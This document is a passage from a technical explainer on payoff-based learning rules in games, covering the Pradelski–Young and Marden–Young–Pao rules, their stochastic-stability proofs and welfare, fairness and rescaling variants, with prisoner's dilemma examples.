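Young's theorem states that for small enough $\varepsilon$ the players are at a pure equilibrium at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. This bound is slightly too high, since $n$ content players who each experiment with probability $\varepsilon$ all play their baseline actions in only about a fraction $1-n\varepsilon$ of rounds. But the share of time spent at a pure equilibrium still approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

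If a game has several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the players play. Talebi simulated a game with one pure equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 2 and another that gives payoffs of 1 and 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the players spent between 12 and 71 per cent of their time at the first, depending on how a discontent player's chance of settling varied with its payoffs. These chances do not shrink as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so they do not affect the resistances, and the selection depends on constants that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

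### Making acceptance depend on payoffs

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, keep the four moods but turn the acceptance probabilities into powers of $\varepsilon$. A content player whose experiment raises its payoff by $\Delta$ adopts the new action with probability $\varepsilon^{G(\Delta)}$. A discontent player that receives $u$ settles on its current action with probability $\varepsilon^{F(u)}$. The exponents are

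$$G(\Delta) = g_2 - g_1\Delta, \qquad F(u) = f_2 - f_1 u,$$

where $g_1$ and $f_1$ are positive. For all gains and payoffs that can occur in the game with $n$ players, the exponents must satisfy

$$0 < G(\Delta) < \frac{1}{2}, \qquad 0 < F(u) < \frac{1}{2n}.$$

Both exponents fall as payoffs rise, so players accept larger gains and higher payoffs more readily. Acceptance depends on the size of the improvement after an experiment, but on the payoff itself after a search. Pradelski and Young argue that a player who has tried many actions at random will care less about its old baseline. Whoever chooses $F$ must know roughly how many players there are to satisfy its bound, but the players themselves need not.

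For the prisoner's dilemma, we can use $F(u) = 0.2 - 0.1u$ and $G(\Delta) = 0.4 - 0.2\Delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a discontent player accepts a payoff of 3/4 with probability 0.56 and a payoff of 1/3 with probability 0.46.

### Why the best equilibrium is selected

Without noise, nobody experiments and discontent players never settle. The recurrence classes are therefore the states in which everyone is content and expects the payoffs of the current joint action, one for each joint action, plus a single class $D$ in which everyone is discontent. Let $S(a)$ be the largest gain that any player can get by switching alone from $a$, which is zero at a pure equilibrium. The lowest resistance of leaving or entering each class is as follows:

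- Leaving a pure equilibrium takes two experiments and has resistance 2.
- Leaving any other joint action takes one experiment, which the player then has to accept. The largest gain is the easiest to accept, so the resistance is $1 + G(S(a))$, which is less than 1.5.
- To get from $D$ to a joint action $a$, every player must accept its payoff there. The probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up to $\sum_i F(U_i(a)) = n f_2 - f_1 W(a)$.

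Welfare affects the selection through this last sum, even though no player knows the others' payoffs. The group stops searching only when every player settles, and each player is more likely to settle if its own payoff is high.

To find the stochastic potentials, we start with a tree rooted at $D$ in which every joint action takes its lowest-resistance exit. If the experiment that starts an exit lowers somebody's payoff, discontent can spread without further resistance, and the exit leads to $D$. If it lowers nobody's payoff, the exit leads to a joint action with larger welfare. Welfare rises along every exit that does not lead to $D$, so the exits contain no cycle and form a tree. We write $R$ for the tree's total resistance.

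To move the root to $a$, remove the exit from $a$ and add an arrow from $D$ to $a$. Pradelski and Young prove that no other tree rooted at $a$ has lower resistance. A detour through a joint action that is better for some player does not help, because that player would later have to become discontent and accept the lower payoff anyway. The potentials are therefore

$$\gamma(a) = R - 2 + n f_2 - f_1 W(a)$$

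if $a$ is a pure equilibrium, and

$$\gamma(a) = R - 1 - G(S(a)) + n f_2 - f_1 W(a)$$

if it is not. The potential of $D$ is $R$, which is larger than either.

An equilibrium's exit resistance exceeds that of any other joint action by $1 - G(S(a))$, which is more than 1/2. Differences in welfare cannot outweigh this gap, because entering any joint action from $D$ has a resistance between 0 and 1/2. So if the game has a pure equilibrium, only pure equilibria are stochastically stable. They all have the same exit resistance, so the rule selects the one with the largest welfare $W$.

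In the coordination game with payoffs 5 and 4, the players therefore settle on (A,A), whereas uniform mistakes and log-linear learning select (B,B). Risk dominance no longer matters because leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, no matter how much a lone experimenter loses.

The preference for the better equilibrium can be slight, though. In Pradelski and Young's example, one equilibrium pays each player 50 and the other 40, and the potentials differ by only 0.02. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this difference makes the better equilibrium about 10 per cent more likely than the other, and the constants that resistances leave out could easily outweigh it.

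Other rules can favour other equilibria. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses a rule whose stable states, in the basic case, are the approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value any player gets. These states minimise the largest exploration probability of any player, so the outcome depends on the worst-off player. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, every player has to accept, so the sum of the players' values matters instead.

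### Games without a pure equilibrium

If there is no pure equilibrium, the second formula applies to every joint action. Substituting $G(S(a)) = g_2 - g_1 S(a)$ and dropping the constants shows that the stable joint actions maximise

$$f_1 W(a) - g_1 S(a).$$

The rule trades welfare against stability. A joint action with large welfare attracts searching players, but a large possible gain for one of them makes it easier to leave. Pradelski and Young give this example:

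| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Row plays B** | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

At every joint action, one of the players wants to switch.

| Joint action | Welfare | Largest gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 60 | 10 |
| (A,B) | 40 | 10 |
| (B,A) | 47 | 6 |
| (B,B) | 30 | 3 |

The outcome depends on the ratio $g_1/f_1$. Below 3.25 the rule selects (A,A), which has the largest welfare. Between 3.25 and about 5.67 it selects (B,A), and above that it selects (B,B), where the temptation to switch is smallest. The rule never selects (A,B), because it is as easy to leave as (A,A) and has lower welfare. A designer who cares only about welfare would make $g_1$ small compared with $f_1$, so that content players hardly distinguish between large and small gains.

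Taupin and colleagues improve the rule for payoffs between 0 and 1. A content player with a baseline payoff of 1 does not experiment, since it cannot do better. If some joint action gives everyone 1, the players eventually reach such an action and stay there permanently. This is compatible with Babichenko's theorem, because these players know the highest possible payoff and can recognise when they have it. If no joint action gives everyone 1, the selection works much as before.

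### The prisoner's dilemma

With the functions chosen above, the prisoner's dilemma has these resistances and potentials:

| Recurrence class | Lowest resistance out | Resistance from $D$ | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1.39 | 0.25 | 4.92 |
| (A,B) and (B,A), each | 1.33 | 0.32 | 5.04 |
| (B,B) | 2 | 0.33 | 4.39 |
| $D$ | 0.25 | – | 6.06 |

When both players are searching, they are more likely to settle on (A,A) than on (B,B), since (A,A) gives them higher payoffs. But (A,A) is easier to leave. A player who tries B there gains only 0.05, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it adopts B about one time in six. If it goes back to A, the column player gets 3/4 again and becomes content. The player is less certain to adopt B than under Young's original rule, so (A,A) lasts longer than it does under that rule. At small noise levels, (B,B) still lasts much longer than (A,A), so only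 (B,B) is stochastically stable.

No permitted choice of $F$ and $G$ changes this, because the bounds always give equilibrium priority over welfare. (B,B) has the advantage because the hopeful and watchful moods let it survive a single experiment. The Marden–Young–Pao rule has only the content and discontent moods, so one experiment can upset (B,B) as well as (A,A), and the higher payoffs at (A,A) can determine which is selected.

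## The Marden–Young–Pao rule and why it maximises total payoff

Marden and colleagues kept only the content and discontent moods, so a single experiment can start the whole group searching, even from an equilibrium. The search ends when every player has accepted its current payoff, which is most likely at the joint action with the largest welfare.

The rule appeared in a 2011 working paper, and Marden and colleagues published it in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* in 2014. The article won the journal's best-paper prize, according to *Recent Papers*, Marden's publication list at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

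### The rule

Each player $i$ has a baseline action $\bar a_i$, a baseline payoff $\bar u_i$ and a mood. All players use the same noise level $\varepsilon$ and the same constant $c$, which is larger than the number of players $n$. Payoffs are at least 0 and below 1. Each round has two steps.

1. A content player plays its baseline action with probability $1-\varepsilon^c$. Otherwise it experiments, choosing each of its other actions with probability $\varepsilon^c/(|A_i|-1)$, where $|A_i|$ is the number of its actions. A discontent player chooses each of its actions with probability $1/|A_i|$.
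2. The player receives a payoff $u_i$. A content player that played its baseline action and received its baseline payoff changes nothing. In every other case, the action just played and the payoff just received become the player's new baseline. The player is then content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u_i}$ and discontent with probability $1-\varepsilon^{1-u_i}$.

A player accepts a payoff if the player is content after applying the second case. Players are more likely to accept higher payoffs. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a player accepts a payoff of 4/5 with probability 0.25, 3/4 with probability 0.18, 1/3 with probability 0.01 and 0 with probability 0.001.

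Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma are content at (B,B), with $c = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. (The proof also works for $c = n$ in this game.) Each player experiments with probability one in a million per round, so half a million rounds pass on average before one of them does. If the row player then tries A, it gets 0 and almost certainly becomes discontent. Under Young's trial-and-error rule it would go back to B, but here it loses its old baseline and starts choosing at random.

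The column player did nothing new, but its payoff rose from 1/3 to 4/5, so it too must accept or become discontent. It becomes discontent three times out of four, even though its payoff more than doubled. If it accepts, it expects 4/5 from then on. As soon as the row player happens to choose B, the column player gets 1/3 again and almost certainly becomes discontent.

Young's rule and Pradelski and Young's rule both compare the payoff from an experiment with the baseline payoff. The Marden–Young–Pao rule uses only whether the payoff has changed, not whether it has improved. If it has changed, the chance of accepting it depends on the new payoff alone, so an agent can abandon a good outcome just after it improves. This would be odd behaviour for a person, but it is acceptable in a control rule for a turbine, and the proof relies on payoffs being accepted this way.

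The rule also needs little memory. After every round, a player's baseline is the action it just played and the payoff it just received, because a content player keeps its baseline only if the round reproduced it. The state of the group therefore consists of the last joint action and each player's mood. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 16 of the 256 combinations of moods, actions and payoffs can occur after the first round.

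### Interdependence and the theorem

The proof requires that discontent can spread from any player to all the others. A game is interdependent if every group of players $J$, apart from the empty group and the whole set, can always change the payoff of somebody outside it. More precisely, whatever the current joint action $a$, the group can switch to some actions $b_J$ that give at least one outsider $i$ a different payoff:

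$$U_i(b_J,\, a_{-J}) \neq U_i(a).$$

Here $a_{-J}$ stands for the actions of everyone outside $J$, which stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only groups to check are the row player and the column player. The row player can change the column player's payoff from 3/4 to 0 when the column player plays A, and from 4/5 to 1/3 when the column player plays B. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so the game is interdependent.

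The group needs to affect only one outsider, and it may be a different outsider for each group. Suppose players stand in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on its own action and its left-hand neighbour's. Any group short of the whole ring contains someone whose right-hand neighbour is outside the group, so the game is interdependent, even though each player directly affects only one other. If the players stand in a line instead, the last one affects nobody else and the condition fails.

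It also fails for the ten drivers choosing between two roads, because a driver on the 12-minute road takes 12 minutes whatever the other nine do. The theorem therefore does not cover this game.

Payoffs are generic when no two joint actions give a player exactly the same payoff. Any change of action then changes everybody's payoff, so every game with generic payoffs is interdependent. This is why Marden and colleagues describe their result as one about games with generic payoffs.

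Their theorem states that if all players in an interdependent game follow the rule, a state is stochastically stable if and only if it meets three conditions:

- the joint action has the largest welfare of all joint actions;
- each player's baseline payoff is the one it gets at that joint action;
- every player is content.

If several joint actions tie for the largest welfare, all of them are stochastically stable. The theorem does not depend on whether a joint action is an equilibrium.

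### Behaviour without noise

Young's theory of perturbed Markov processes requires the process to be regular. Every transition probability is built from factors such as $\varepsilon^c$, $1-\varepsilon^c$ and $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, so it behaves like a fixed power of $\varepsilon$. The process must also be able to get from every state to every other, but it cannot return to a state in which a player's baseline payoff is inconsistent with the last joint action, because every round brings the two into line. Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2016), in *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, avoid this problem by starting every player discontent and counting only the states that the process can reach from there.

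At $\varepsilon = 0$, content players never experiment, and a player whose payoff changes always becomes discontent. Discontent players never become content, so the set of discontent players can grow but not shrink, which leaves three cases.

If all players are content and their baseline payoffs match what the current joint action gives them, each player repeats its action, gets the same payoff and stays content. Each such state is therefore a recurrence class by itself. There is one for each joint action, and $C^0$ denotes the set of these states.

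If everyone is discontent, the players choose at random forever and keep returning to every joint action. These states form a single recurrence class, $D$.

Let $J$ be the set of discontent players in a mixed state, where some players are content and others discontent. By interdependence, the players in $J$ have a combination of actions that would change the payoff of some content player. They choose at random, so they eventually play this combination, and the content player becomes discontent. The same argument then applies to the larger group, until every player is discontent. In the ring, for example, discontent passes from each player to its right-hand neighbour, all the way round. Mixed states are therefore never recurrent.

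The argument also requires payoffs to stay below 1. A player that received exactly 1 would accept it with probability $\varepsilon^0 = 1$. Discontent could then fail to spread, and if some joint action gave everyone 1, players in $D$ would eventually settle on that action without any noise, so $D$ would not be a recurrence class.

The prisoner's dilemma has five recurrence classes: four content states and $D$. Eight of the 16 states that can occur are mixed, and the process passes through them only briefly. A game with $n$ players and $k$ actions per player has $k^n + 1$ classes.

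### Leaving a joint action

An experiment has resistance $c$, and accepting a payoff $u$ has resistance $1-u$. Every other event, including becoming discontent, has resistance zero.

Nothing changes in a content state until somebody experiments, so every exit has resistance at least $c$. One experiment is also enough to reach $D$. The experimenter can become discontent without further resistance, because its payoff is below 1, and its discontent can then spread to everyone. So for every content state $z$,

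$$r(z \to D) = c.$$

The resistance is the same at every joint action. It does not depend on how much the experimenter gains or loses, or on how many players the experimenter affects.

With uniform mistakes or under Pradelski and Young's rule, by contrast, a joint action can win by being harder to leave than the others.

### Why payoffs add up

The other half of the proof concerns the return from $D$. Suppose all $n$ players are discontent and happen to choose the joint action $a$. Player $i$ accepts its payoff with probability $\varepsilon^{1-U_i(a)}$. Given the joint action, the players accept or refuse independently of each other, so the probability that all of them accept is the product

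$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon^{\,1-U_i(a)} = \varepsilon^{\,\sum_i (1-U_i(a))} = \varepsilon^{\,n-W(a)}.$$

Welfare affects the process much as it does under Pradelski and Young's rule. Each player's payoff $u$ determines a small probability with exponent $1-u$. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and because these are powers of the same number, their exponents add. Each exponent decreases linearly with the payoff, so the total depends on the unweighted sum of the payoffs.

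In the prisoner's dilemma at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probabilities of acceptance are:

| Joint action | Row accepts | Column accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.0316 |
| (B,A) | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| (A,B) | 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.00025 |
| (B,B) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The row player is more likely to accept at (B,A) than at (A,A), because it gets 4/5 instead of 3/4. But the column player gets nothing at (B,A) and refuses 999 times out of 1,000. Both players accept at the same time about 126 times as often at (A,A) as at (B,A), and 316 times as often as at (B,B).

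The players need not accept in the same round. The row player may accept 3/4 at (A,A) while the column player refuses. The row player then keeps playing A, and the column player has another chance to accept if it soon happens to play A again. This route involves the same two acceptances, so its total resistance is also 0.5.

No cheaper route exists. As Shah and Marden point out, a player that ends up content with a certain baseline, after starting from some other state, must have accepted that baseline payoff along the way. Every route from $D$ to the content state $z$ at $a$ therefore contains an acceptance by every player, and

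$$r(D \to z) = n - W(a).$$

A move from one content state to another can always go through $D$, so its resistance is at most $c + n - W(a')$, where $a'$ is the new joint action. If $c$ is larger than $n$, this bound is less than $2c$. A move of least resistance therefore involves at most one experiment.

### The stochastic potentials

We now need the tree of least resistance for each class. For the content state $z$ at joint action $a$, let every other content state have an arrow to $D$, and let $D$ have an arrow to $z$. There are $|C^0|-1$ other content states, so the total resistance is

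$$\gamma(z) = c\,(|C^0|-1) + n - W(a).$$

No tree rooted at $z$ can have lower resistance. Every other content state must have an outgoing arrow, and each of these arrows includes at least one experiment, so together they contribute at least $c(|C^0|-1)$. The tree must also contain a route from $D$ to $z$, along which every player must accept its payoff at $a$. This contributes at least $n-W(a)$. Experiments and acceptances are different events, so the two bounds can be added.

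Marden and colleagues prove the same lower bound by rebuilding the tree. If the route from $D$ to $z$ passes through $m$ other content states, its resistance is at least $mc + n - W(a)$. They replace it with a direct arrow from $D$ to $z$ and an arrow from each of the $m$ states to $D$, with total resistance exactly $mc + n - W(a)$. Any remaining arrow between two content states has resistance at least $c$, so they can redirect it to $D$ without increasing the total. The result is the simple tree in which every route to $z$ goes through $D$.

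In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a tree rooted at (A,A) might lead from $D$ to (B,A) and then to (A,A), while (A,B) and (B,B) lead to $D$. With $c = 2$, the step from $D$ to (B,A) has resistance 1.2, because the two players have to accept payoffs of 4/5 and 0. The step from (B,A) to (A,A) has resistance 2.5, because it takes one experiment and two acceptances of 3/4. The two arrows into $D$ bring the total to 7.7. If $D$ instead leads directly to (A,A), and (B,A) leads to $D$, the total falls to 6.5. The difference of 1.2 is the resistance of the acceptances at (B,A), which the direct route avoids.

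It remains to rule out $D$ itself. A tree rooted at $D$ has an arrow out of every content state, so its least resistance is $c|C^0|$. Take such a tree and a joint action $a$ with the largest welfare. Removing the arrow from its content state to $D$ and adding one in the opposite direction gives a tree rooted at that content state. The total changes by

$$n - W(a) - c,$$

which is negative because $c$ is larger than $n$. So $D$ is not stochastically stable. The players do search, but they spend a vanishing share of their time doing it.

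This step needs only that $c$ exceed $n$ minus the largest welfare, which is a weaker condition than $c > n$. In an interdependent game, some player must get a positive payoff at some joint action, because otherwise nobody could change anyone's payoff. The largest welfare is therefore positive, so $c = n$ always works. Shah and Marden allow $c = n$, and Marden and colleagues use $c = n = 2$ in their own examples. A designer who does not know the largest welfare in advance cannot safely choose $c$ below $n$.

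The first term of $\gamma(z)$ is the same for every content state. It can be very large, since $|C^0|$ is the number of joint actions, but it cancels when we compare content states. Their values of $\gamma$ therefore differ only in $n - W(a)$, which is smallest where welfare is largest, and this completes the proof.

### The prisoner's dilemma

With $c = 2$, the resistances and potentials are:

| Recurrence class | Lowest resistance out | Resistance from $D$ | Stochastic potential |
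|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| (A,B) and (B,A), each | 2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| (B,B) | 2 | 1.33 | 7.33 |
| $D$ | 0.5 | – | 8 |

(A,A) is the only stochastically stable joint action, although each player could gain 0.05 by leaving it. The equilibrium (B,B) has the highest potential of the four joint actions.

Whether a joint action is an equilibrium matters little under this rule. If one player experiments at (A,A) or (B,B), the next joint action is (A,B) or (B,A), and both players' payoffs differ from their baselines. From that round on, the process has the same probabilities in both cases. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the players next settle on (A,A) with a probability of about 97 per cent, whichever of the two they have just left. The temptation to play B at (A,A) does not affect how often a player tries it, and a player who tries it has only a one-in-four chance of accepting the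 resulting payoff of 4/5.

If the row player does accept, it soon loses the 4/5. The column player gets 0 and searches, and when it plays B, the row player's payoff drops to 1/3. The row player then almost always becomes discontent too.

### How much of the time the players are at the efficient joint action

The formula for comparing two states' shares gives, for joint actions $a$ and $a'$,

$$\frac{\mu^\varepsilon(a)}{\mu^\varepsilon(a')} \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\,W(a')-W(a)}.$$

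The ratio depends on the welfare gap between the two joint actions and on a constant $C$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the constants for the four content states are equal, so $C = 1$. Relative to (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A) each have a share of $\varepsilon^{0.7}$, and (B,B) has a share of $\varepsilon^{0.83}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, these shares are 0.0079 and 0.0032. The share of $D$ is negligible, so the process spends about 98 per cent of its time at (A,A).

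This is an approximation for small $\varepsilon$. With only 16 states, one can also solve for the long-run shares directly:

| Noise level | (A,A), approximate share | (A,A), direct solution | Average stay at a joint action | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 84% | 5,000 rounds | 29 rounds |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 500,000 rounds | 74 rounds |
| 0.0001 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 50 million rounds | 190 rounds |

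The approximation is too optimistic at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ because some probabilities that it treats as small are not. For example, a player accepts a payoff of 3/4 with probability 0.32.

When the constants are equal, the shares of the content states are proportional to $\varepsilon^{-W(a)}$. Setting $\varepsilon = e^{-1/T}$ turns this into $e^{W(a)/T}$, the weight of $a$ in the Gibbs distribution of log-linear learning with welfare as the potential. Here the players approximate that distribution while reacting only to their own original payoffs. In other games the constants can differ, and then only the exponents match.

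The theorem describes the share of time that joint actions are played and does not imply that play converges. Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, criticise the rule as first proposed for this and try to prove that it converges.

### Small differences in welfare

At a given noise level, the rule favours the efficient joint action more strongly when the welfare gap between it and the other joint actions is larger. The 2011 working paper uses a different prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1/2 if they cooperate and 1/3 if neither does. A lone defector gets 2/3 and the other player gets 0. Welfare is 1 for joint cooperation and 2/3 for each of the other three joint actions. The potentials are 7 for joint cooperation and 7.33 for the rest.

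Joint cooperation is the only stochastically stable outcome there too, but the gap is only 1/3. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the approximate formula gives each of the other three joint actions a tenth of joint cooperation's share, since $0.001^{1/3} = 0.1$. Both players therefore cooperate only about 77 per cent of the time. Raising this to 98 per cent requires lowering $\varepsilon$ to about 0.0000003.

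The scale of the payoffs matters for the same reason. Dividing every payoff in the running example by ten changes neither the equilibrium nor the efficient joint action, but it shrinks the welfare gaps from 0.7 and 0.83 to 0.07 and 0.083. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the players then play (A,A) for only about 36 per cent of the time they are content. The theorem holds for any payoffs in the interval from 0 to 1, but a designer should scale them to span as much of that interval as possible.

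Rescaling each player's payoffs separately, however, may change which joint action the rule selects. If we divide only the column player's payoffs by 20, (B,A) becomes efficient and the rule makes it stable, although the column player gets nothing there. The potentials differ by 0.0125, so at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the players still spend more than 90% as much time at (A,A) as at (B,A). The rule counts a unit of payoff equally for every player, and it has no information with which to weight players' payoffs differently.

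### The choice of c and the starting point

The constant $c$ affects how long the players stay at each joint action. With two players, somebody experiments about once every $1/(2\varepsilon^c)$ rounds. Changing $c$ does not change which joint action has the largest share among the content states, because $c$ adds the same amount to all their potentials.

Players stay content equally long at good and bad joint actions. With $c = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a pair that starts out content at (B,B) remains there for half a million rounds on average. With $c = 1$ it would leave after about 500 rounds. A $c$ of 1 is below the value that Marden and colleagues require, but in the prisoner's dilemma any $c$ above 0.5 makes (A,A) stable, because the largest welfare is 1.5. However, the players search more often with the lower $c$. Each search takes about 74 rounds and a new one starts after about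 500 rounds of contentment, and the share of time that they are content at (A,A) falls from 97 to about 85 per cent.

A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the game needs a larger $c$ when there are more players. With three players, $c = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, somebody experiments about once in 330 million rounds. A simulation of 20 million rounds that starts with everyone content would have a 94 per cent chance of containing no experiments. In that case, the players would repeat their first joint action throughout, however inefficient, and the simulation would provide no evidence about the theorem.

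Ramesh and colleagues avoid this wait by starting every player discontent. In the prisoner's dilemma at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, two discontent players settle after 73 rounds on average, and they settle on (A,A) 97.5 per cent of the time. The first joint action they settle on is therefore efficient about as often as the long-run distribution predicts, and they reach it half a million rounds before the first experiment is due. Starting discontent helps much less with many players, because all of them have to accept the same joint action.

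## Changing the rule to select weighted, fair or correlated outcomes

Under the Marden–Young–Pao rule, each player accepts a payoff $u$ with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, which is why the group maximises the sum of payoffs. A designer can make the players maximise a different objective by changing the exponent, and the same proof still applies.

### A general acceptance rule

Suppose player $i$ accepts a payoff $u$ with probability

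$$\varepsilon^{\,b_i(1-g_i(u))},$$

where $b_i$ is a positive constant and $g_i$ is an increasing function with values of at least 0 and below 1. The rest of the rule stays the same. Every exponent is still positive, so the process without noise behaves as before, and its recurrence classes are again the content states and the class $D$ in which everyone is discontent. Leaving a content state still takes one experiment, with resistance $c$.

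Only the return from $D$ changes. For the content state $z$ at the joint action $a$, the players' acceptance exponents now add up to

$$r(D \to z) = \sum_i b_i - \sum_i b_i\, g_i(U_i(a)).$$

If $c$ is larger than $\sum_i b_i$, the tree argument works as before and gives

$$\gamma(z) = c\,(|C^0|-1) + \sum_i b_i - \sum_i b_i\, g_i(U_i(a)).$$

Only the last term depends on the joint action, so the stochastically stable joint actions are those that maximise $\sum_i b_i\, g_i(U_i(a))$. Setting $b_i = 1$ and $g_i(u) = u$ gives the original rule. Shah and Marden derive the case in which $g_i(u) = u$ and one player's $b$ differs from the others'. That player may have chosen it for private gain.

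### Weights and products

With $g_i(u) = u$, the players maximise the weighted sum $\sum_i b_i U_i(a)$. A player with a smaller $b$ accepts low payoffs more often. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a player with $b = 1$ accepts a payoff of 0 only 0.1 per cent of the time, while one with $b = 1/20$ accepts it 71 per cent of the time. The group has to wait for the choosier player, so that player's payoff counts for more. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from (A,A) to (B,A) gains the row player 0.05 and loses the column player 0.75, so the rule selects (B,A) only if the row player's weight is more than 15 times the column player's. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), whose players also send one-bit messages, applies the weights to the payoffs themselves and requires each player's weight times its payoff to stay below 1.

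A logarithm turns the sum into a product. Since the logarithm of 0 is not finite, the designer picks a small floor $\delta$ and treats any lower payoff as $\delta$. For payoffs between $\delta$ and 1, let

$$g(u) = 1 - \frac{\ln(1/u)}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

This function rises from 0 at $u = \delta$ towards 1. With $b = 1$, the probability of acceptance simplifies to

$$\varepsilon^{\,\ln(1/u)/\ln(1/\delta)} = u^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

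The probability that everyone accepts is the product of the payoffs raised to the power $k$, so the rule selects the joint action with the largest product. Engineers call this proportional fairness. It penalises outcomes that leave one player with very little, because a payoff near zero makes the product small. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) tests both objectives on one randomly drawn game with seven players who communicate over a network. It also uses a small floor for the logarithm.

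In the following game for two players, the sum, the product and the smallest payoff each favour a different joint action:

| Joint action | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Sum | Product | Smallest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.9 | 0.3 | **1.20** | 0.270 | 0.30 |
| (B,A) | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.15 | **0.315** | 0.45 |
| (A,B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | **0.50** |
| (B,B) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

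With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the power $k$ is 1.5. Two searching players who try (B,A) both accept with probability 0.18, compared with 0.14 at (A,A). This slight preference for the larger product becomes stronger as $\varepsilon$ falls, because $k$ grows.

### What rescaling does to efficiency

The original rule selects (A,A) in this game. If the row player's payoffs are halved, the sums for the four joint actions in the table become 0.75, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.25, and the rule selects (B,A). If the row player's payoffs are instead cut to a fifth of their original values, the sums are 0.48, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.22, and the rule selects (A,B). In both cases the row player ranks the four outcomes in the same order as before, and the column player's payoffs are unchanged.

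The product avoids this problem as long as the payoffs stay above the floor, because halving one player's payoffs halves every product. However, adding a constant to one player's payoffs can change the ranking by products, though not the ranking by sums. If the column player gets 0.3 more at every joint action, the product is largest at (A,A) instead of (B,A). A designer therefore has to choose the scale of each player's payoffs when using sums and the zero point when using products.

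Nonlinear transformations can change even more. In a proof, Shah and Marden take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 and a lone defector gets 0.8. They replace one player's payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. This preserves the order of that player's payoffs, but the largest sum of payoffs moves from mutual cooperation to the outcome in which that player defects alone.

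Suitable increasing functions $g_i$ can make the rule select any Pareto optimal joint action $a^*$. Suppose each $g_i$ is close to 0 for payoffs below $U_i(a^*)$ and jumps to about 0.9 at $U_i(a^*)$, rising only slightly on either side of the jump. Then every $g_i$ is about 0.9 at $a^*$. Because $a^*$ is Pareto optimal, any joint action with different payoffs gives at least one player less than $a^*$ does, so the sum is lower by almost 0.9. Conversely, if the functions are strictly increasing, the rule selects only Pareto optimal joint actions, since an alternative that is better for someone and worse for nobody would have a larger sum.

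Without a common scale for payoffs, the theorem of Marden and colleagues guarantees only Pareto optimality, and the choice of scale determines which Pareto-optimal outcome the learning rule selects.

### When one dissatisfied player is enough

In all these variants, every joint action is equally hard to leave, and payoffs affect only how hard it is to reach. Now suppose the opposite: payoffs determine the resistance $e(z)$ of leaving a recurrence class $z$, and this resistance is the same for every destination. A tree rooted at $z$ has one exit from every other class, so every such tree has the same total resistance:

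$$\gamma(z) = \sum_{w} e(w) - e(z).$$

The stochastically stable class is the one that is hardest to leave.

Let player $i$ start exploring with probability $\varepsilon^{f(u_i)}$, where $f$ is positive and increasing, and suppose that exploration by any one player can unsettle the group. The probability of an exit is then of the order of

$$\sum_i \varepsilon^{f(u_i)},$$

and the term with the smallest exponent dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small. The exit resistance is therefore $\min_i f(u_i)$, which depends only on the player with the lowest payoff, and the rule selects the class in which the lowest payoff is largest.

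With $f(u) = u$, such a rule would select (A,B) in the table, but only at very low noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probability of leaving is 0.063 at (A,B) and 0.053 at (B,A), because two players with payoffs of 0.5 together explore more often than one with 0.45 and one with 0.7. If all joint actions are equally easy to reach, play spends the most time at (A,B) only when $\varepsilon$ is below about two in a million.

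### Testing beliefs

Yang and Wu build a learning process with this property in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*. Each player has a belief about how likely the others are to choose each action. It plays a smooth best reply, which means that it chooses actions with logit probabilities based on the average payoff it expects from each. The players keep these probabilities fixed for a long block of rounds, called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, each player does the following:

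1. With a fixed probability, it tests its belief against the actions it has observed. Otherwise it keeps the belief.
2. If the observed frequencies are too far from the belief, it draws a new belief at random.
3. If the belief passes the test, it still draws a new one with probability $\varepsilon^{f_i(u)}$, where $u$ is the payoff it expects.

Epochs must be long enough that test errors are rarer than exploration. The required number of rounds grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The process is uncoupled but not payoff-based, because players see each other's actions and know their own payoff functions.

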